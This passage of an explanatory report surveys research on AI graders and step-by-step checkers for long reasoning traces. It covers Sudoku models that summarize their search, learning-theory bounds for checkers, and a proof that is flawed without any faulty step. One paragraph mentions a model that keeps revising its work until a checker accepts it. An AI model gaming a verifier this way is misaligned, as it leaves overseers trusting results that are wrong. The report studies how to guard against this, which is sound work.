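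The size of the gaps depends partly on the dataset's mix of true and false statements. In the "if … then" family, 99% of the training statements were true, but only 14% of the test statements were. The models that gave an immediate answer correctly labeled 91% of the true test statements but only 27% of the false ones, so they seem largely to have learned to answer "true". When true and false statements count equally, their accuracy is 59%, against 67% to 70% for the models that wrote out their search. This weighting shrinks the advantage of writing from about 42 percentage points to about 10.

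The pigeonhole result has a different weakness. All 51,000 statements in that family come from 36 underlying problems, written with every possible placement of brackets. If versions of the same problem fell on both sides of the length cutoff, a model could reuse the answer it had learned without reasoning about the problem. A family this narrow may make answering immediately look more effective than it is.

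Tong and colleagues also had Lean check some of the searches written by one 7-billion-parameter model for each family. As with the DeepSeek grader, a correct verdict didn't guarantee correct reasoning. In the "if … then" family, only 39% of the correct verdicts came with a correct trace. None of the 15 pigeonhole statements that the model declared true came with a valid proof.

The experiment covers models that imitate a fixed search procedure that visits every dead end. Many current models develop their own reasoning through reinforcement learning, and they might find procedures with fewer steps. The experiment also doesn't show that written reasoning fails on long inputs in general, since Scout, which writes an analysis before its verdict, handled long agent runs after training on long ones.

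### Cutting long work into short pieces

When traces get too long, developers can try splitting them into short pieces. For example, they can cut a log of 10,000 entries into 100 blocks of 100, with the claimed state written at every boundary. The checker then tests whether the entries in each block turn the state at the start into the state at the end. If every block passes and the first state is right, the last one must be right too. Each check covers only 100 entries, and all the checks can run in parallel. The checker could still fail on a block with an unusual number of toggles, because splitting the log only removes the problem of length.

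*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why short solutions can be combined into long ones. In a finite automaton, the current state contains everything about the past that can affect the future, so any block is a complete problem of its own. The paper uses this property to reduce the number of labelled states needed for training. When a learner chooses which states to have labelled and builds long solutions from short ones, that number grows more slowly than any power of the sequence length T. Labelling every step would take at least T labels.

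They acknowledge two strong simplifications: the next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol, and nothing is random. The first is less restrictive because a state can be a whole passage of text, but a language model normally uses all the preceding text.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) trained transformers to solve Sudoku by imitating a program that fills in cells, backtracks when it gets stuck and tries again. After every 512 tokens, the model summarizes the current state of the search, then continues from that summary alone.

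One such model was trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens to solve. It solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which each take 1 million to 9 million tokens, or roughly 240 to 2,200 times the longest training example.

A puzzle of a million tokens has about 2,000 segments, and one of 9 million has about 17,600. If a single bad segment ruins a solution, a 92% success rate requires a failure rate of between one in 23,000 segments and one in 210,000, depending on the puzzle's length.

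Models that kept the whole trace in context did worse. A six-layer model trained on traces of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly long before reaching that length, although six layers were enough for the version with summaries. Adding two layers fixed this, but the eight-layer models still failed on puzzles that needed much longer traces than those in training. Greater numerical precision made almost no difference.

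The summaries work because a hard Sudoku needs more steps than an easy one but no more memory. The board always has 81 cells, and a summary of the search stays about the same size however long the search runs. Brösamle and Eckstein say the extreme generalization depends on this. But when a grader reads a long proof, a later step might use any earlier definition or intermediate result. The grader's summaries therefore have to grow with the proof or leave things out, and it may not be obvious until much later which omission mattered.

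The Sudoku models also learned from a program that produced a perfect summary every time, and nobody has such a program for essays or informal arguments.

### What learning theory guarantees for step checkers

A checker that judges a solution one step at a time might seem to escape the problem of length, since each judgment concerns only one step. Balcan and colleagues give some support for this. Their measure of a family H of possible checkers is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination of YES and NO. If traces have at most T steps, the number of labelled traces that is enough for an error rate of ε with probability 1 − δ is at most a constant multiple of

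(1/ε) · (VCdim(H) · log T + log(1/δ)).

This number depends on the maximum trace length T only through log T. Raising T from 100 to 10,000 steps doubles the logarithm, so it at most doubles the number. The error rate ε is measured over whole traces, and a checker counts as correct on a trace only if it accepts every step before the first fault and rejects the faulty one. The bound therefore already accounts for errors accumulating over many steps.

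Like Balcan and colleagues' bound for a finite family, the guarantee covers only traces from the training distribution, so it doesn't provide length generalization. They leave checkers for arbitrarily long traces as an open question.

They also study a stricter goal, which requires that on most problems the checker never accept a faulty trace, whatever its source. This protects against a model that keeps revising its work until something passes, but the problems must still resemble those in training. If each training problem has only a few accepted solutions and comes with all of them, the number of problems needed grows with log|H|. Any step that departs from those solutions counts as wrong, so the training data doesn't need to include examples of bad steps. However, the checker may then reject a correct proof that takes an unfamiliar approach.

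If each problem has many acceptable solutions and the learner sees only one random example per problem, the number of training examples needed can grow in proportion to |H| rather than log|H|. For a million candidate checkers, |H| is 1,000,000 and log|H| is about 14.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Traces can arrive in any order and can depend on the checker's earlier verdicts, and the paper bounds the checker's total number of mistakes. It counts wrongly accepted steps separately from wrongly rejected ones because the two errors have different consequences when a checker guides a model that is writing a solution.

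Suppose the model's next step is right only 20% of the time, and it retries rejected steps, as the small self-checking networks did. Without a checker, a 100-step solution would almost never be fully correct. With a perfect checker, allowing up to 50 tries per step gives a 99.9% chance of finishing, and a 10,000-step solution needs only about 71 tries per step for the same chance.

If the checker rejects half of all correct steps, the model needs about twice as many tries. If it accepts one wrong step in a thousand, about a third of the finished 100-step solutions contain a mistake, because the model makes so many wrong attempts. *Verify to Amplify* shows that a learner can trade one kind of error for the other, and that in some families of checkers, allowing one more wrong acceptance prevents an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections.

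The theory assumes that each step can be judged "locally". In *Verify to Amplify*, this means that the checker can judge a step given the problem and all the steps before it, whereas in the parity log a checker needs only the neighboring state and entry. To judge step 1,000, the checker may need any of the 999 steps before it. Judging one step at a time narrows the question, but the input still grows with every step, and a transformer can still fail to find the earlier step on which the answer depends.

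### A flaw with no faulty step

Some flaws are not in any step. Suppose the problem is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and a model writes this proof.

| Step | Text | Valid given what came before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose n is even, so n = 2k for some whole number k. | Yes |
| 2 | Then n² + n = 4k² + 2k. | Yes |
| 3 | This equals 2(2k² + k), so n² + n is even. | Yes |

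Every step is valid, but the proof never deals with odd numbers. A checker that looks for the first faulty step will correctly report none. Balcan and colleagues state that their definition doesn't test whether a trace completes the proof, and *Verify to Amplify* likewise doesn't require steps to make progress toward an answer. Checking only for faulty steps may be acceptable when the goal is to keep an agent from ever taking an unsafe action, but it isn't enough for grading proofs.

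If the model adds a fourth step, "So n² + n is even for every whole number n", the proof then contains a faulty step, but a checker can detect the fault only if it still has access to step 1. A checker that receives only steps 3 and 4 could easily accept both, since step 3 ends by stating that n² + n is even. If 40 pages separate the assumption from the conclusion, a summary has to retain the assumption through all 40.

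The failure in the parity log could be repaired by writing beside every step what remains to be proved. Step 1 would then have the note "still to do: odd n", and the checker would reject any proof that ends with something still on the list. Lean similarly accepts a proof only when no goals remain. In ordinary prose, a person or a model has to write the list, and if they leave out the odd case, checking the later steps will not reveal the omission.
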